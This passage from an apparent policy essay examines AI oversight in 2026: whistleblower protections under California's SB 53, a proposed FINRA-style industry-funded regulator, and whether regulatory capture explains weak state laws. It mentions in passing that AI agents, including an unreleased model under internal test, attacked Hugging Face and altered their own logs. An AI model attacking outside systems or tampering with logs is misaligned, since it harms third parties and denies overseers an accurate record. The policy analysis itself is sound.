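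The American testing body, part of the standards agency NIST, has a narrower job. Mehta notes that since 2025 it has concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that it has no power to demand incident reports. Its work could help an official decide whether to restrict a model that assists hackers, but not whether to let the same model screen job applicants.

### Protecting employees who speak up

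Employees can supply a fact that most other routes miss, which is what the company knew and when.

SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates on any investigation that follows. The law protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

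The wording matters because the person who sees a problem may not work on safety. An engineer with no formal responsibility for such risks might notice, while repairing a database, that agents had altered their logs. California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a dangerous event may break no law. For example, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to the state.

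New York's law contained no equivalent protection when it passed, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps*. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal reporting duties among the additions in Illinois. But an internal channel mainly informs the company, and even a company that handles every complaint properly can decide not to tell anyone outside.

There is little evidence yet on how well these protections work. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, so many are willing to criticise their industry in public. Employees take a much greater personal risk when they hand over an internal warning, which gives a regulator a specific document or failure to check, as a public letter does not.

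### A regulator paid for by the industry

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The securities industry funds FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models to Hassabis's proposed FINRA-style body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to sell a model in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

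*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Officials later circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order went no further. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September relies on the companies' own controls and auditors and does not create a self-regulatory body.

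Supporters of an industry-funded body can make a serious case that it would be well informed. The people best able to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and the body could afford to hire some of them. It would also see several companies' models before release, so if it found an attack that worked on one, it could try the same attack on the others. Developers have little reason to report such shared weaknesses.

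The money creates a conflict of interest, which the Council on Foreign Relations compares to the one in credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, so an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing business to a rival. This comparison fits competing private verifiers better than it fits a single national body like FINRA, because a company could not take its model to a competitor.

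A single body has a different weakness, its board. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members, but critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time until the board no longer puts the public first. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore suggests letting companies pay for shared testing equipment, but using only money from outside the industry to fund decisions about what "safe" means.

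FINRA also has a strong public supervisor, the SEC. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, that the SEC oversees and approves its work, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. Even so, Better Markets, a campaign group they quote, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An American AI body would start without a comprehensive federal AI law to enforce. Delegation works best within a limit set by a public authority, and no authority would have set one for this body.

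The review period would also leave a gap. Hassabis's plan focuses on models that are about to go on sale, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and taking an internal test. A developer could submit every product on time without revealing anything about what its agents did in the months before.

Not every large company wants such a regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. His objection weakens the prediction that the whole industry would welcome a regulator it paid for. It also suggests another danger, that a few companies could control rules that bind the rest.

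### Does "capture" describe the record?

Regulatory capture is hard to prove, because a researcher has to work out what officials would have written with the same facts but without the companies' influence. Most research on AI policy records who had access and which proposals survived. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Capture would produce this pattern, but so might cautious legislators who understood little of the technology and copied practices they already knew to be feasible.

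SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that OpenAI opposed it, arguing that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the dangers hypothetical. SB 53 became law a year later without the audits or the shutdown requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying had weakened that bill too.

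Legislators kept the requirement that developers write documents but dropped the audits that would have let outsiders check them. A company protecting private information would want that result. But legislators also had ordinary reasons to hesitate over audits, since in 2024 there were few qualified auditors and no public case of agents attacking another company.

Other evidence fits the capture theory badly. Illinois enacted mandatory audits more than a week before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its legislators did not need a scandal to go beyond California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, when he ran for Congress in 2026. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company asked in August for SB 53 to cover more.

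OpenAI may have had more than one motive. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI had already endorsed the shared state template as a basis for a national standard. A large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a small rival, and it may prefer one familiar set of rules to a stricter federal law. Acting on these motives would be a form of influence, but the public could still gain if the rules gave regulators better information.

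People also move between AI developers and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the bargain behind SB 53, in which companies manage and disclose their risks and the state checks their claims. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California report that first set out this approach and now works at Anthropic. Another has joined the state office that receives the companies' filings, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves carry knowledge in both directions, but they don't show that anyone slanted their advice.

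"Capture" is therefore too strong a word for most of what happened in California up to 2025. Officials relied on companies for information, and companies lobbied successfully against outside checks. Newsom's November proposals will be a better test of capture, because legislators now know about the Hugging Face attack and how little they learned through SB 53. If they drop compulsory audits again, lobbying will be a better explanation than ignorance.
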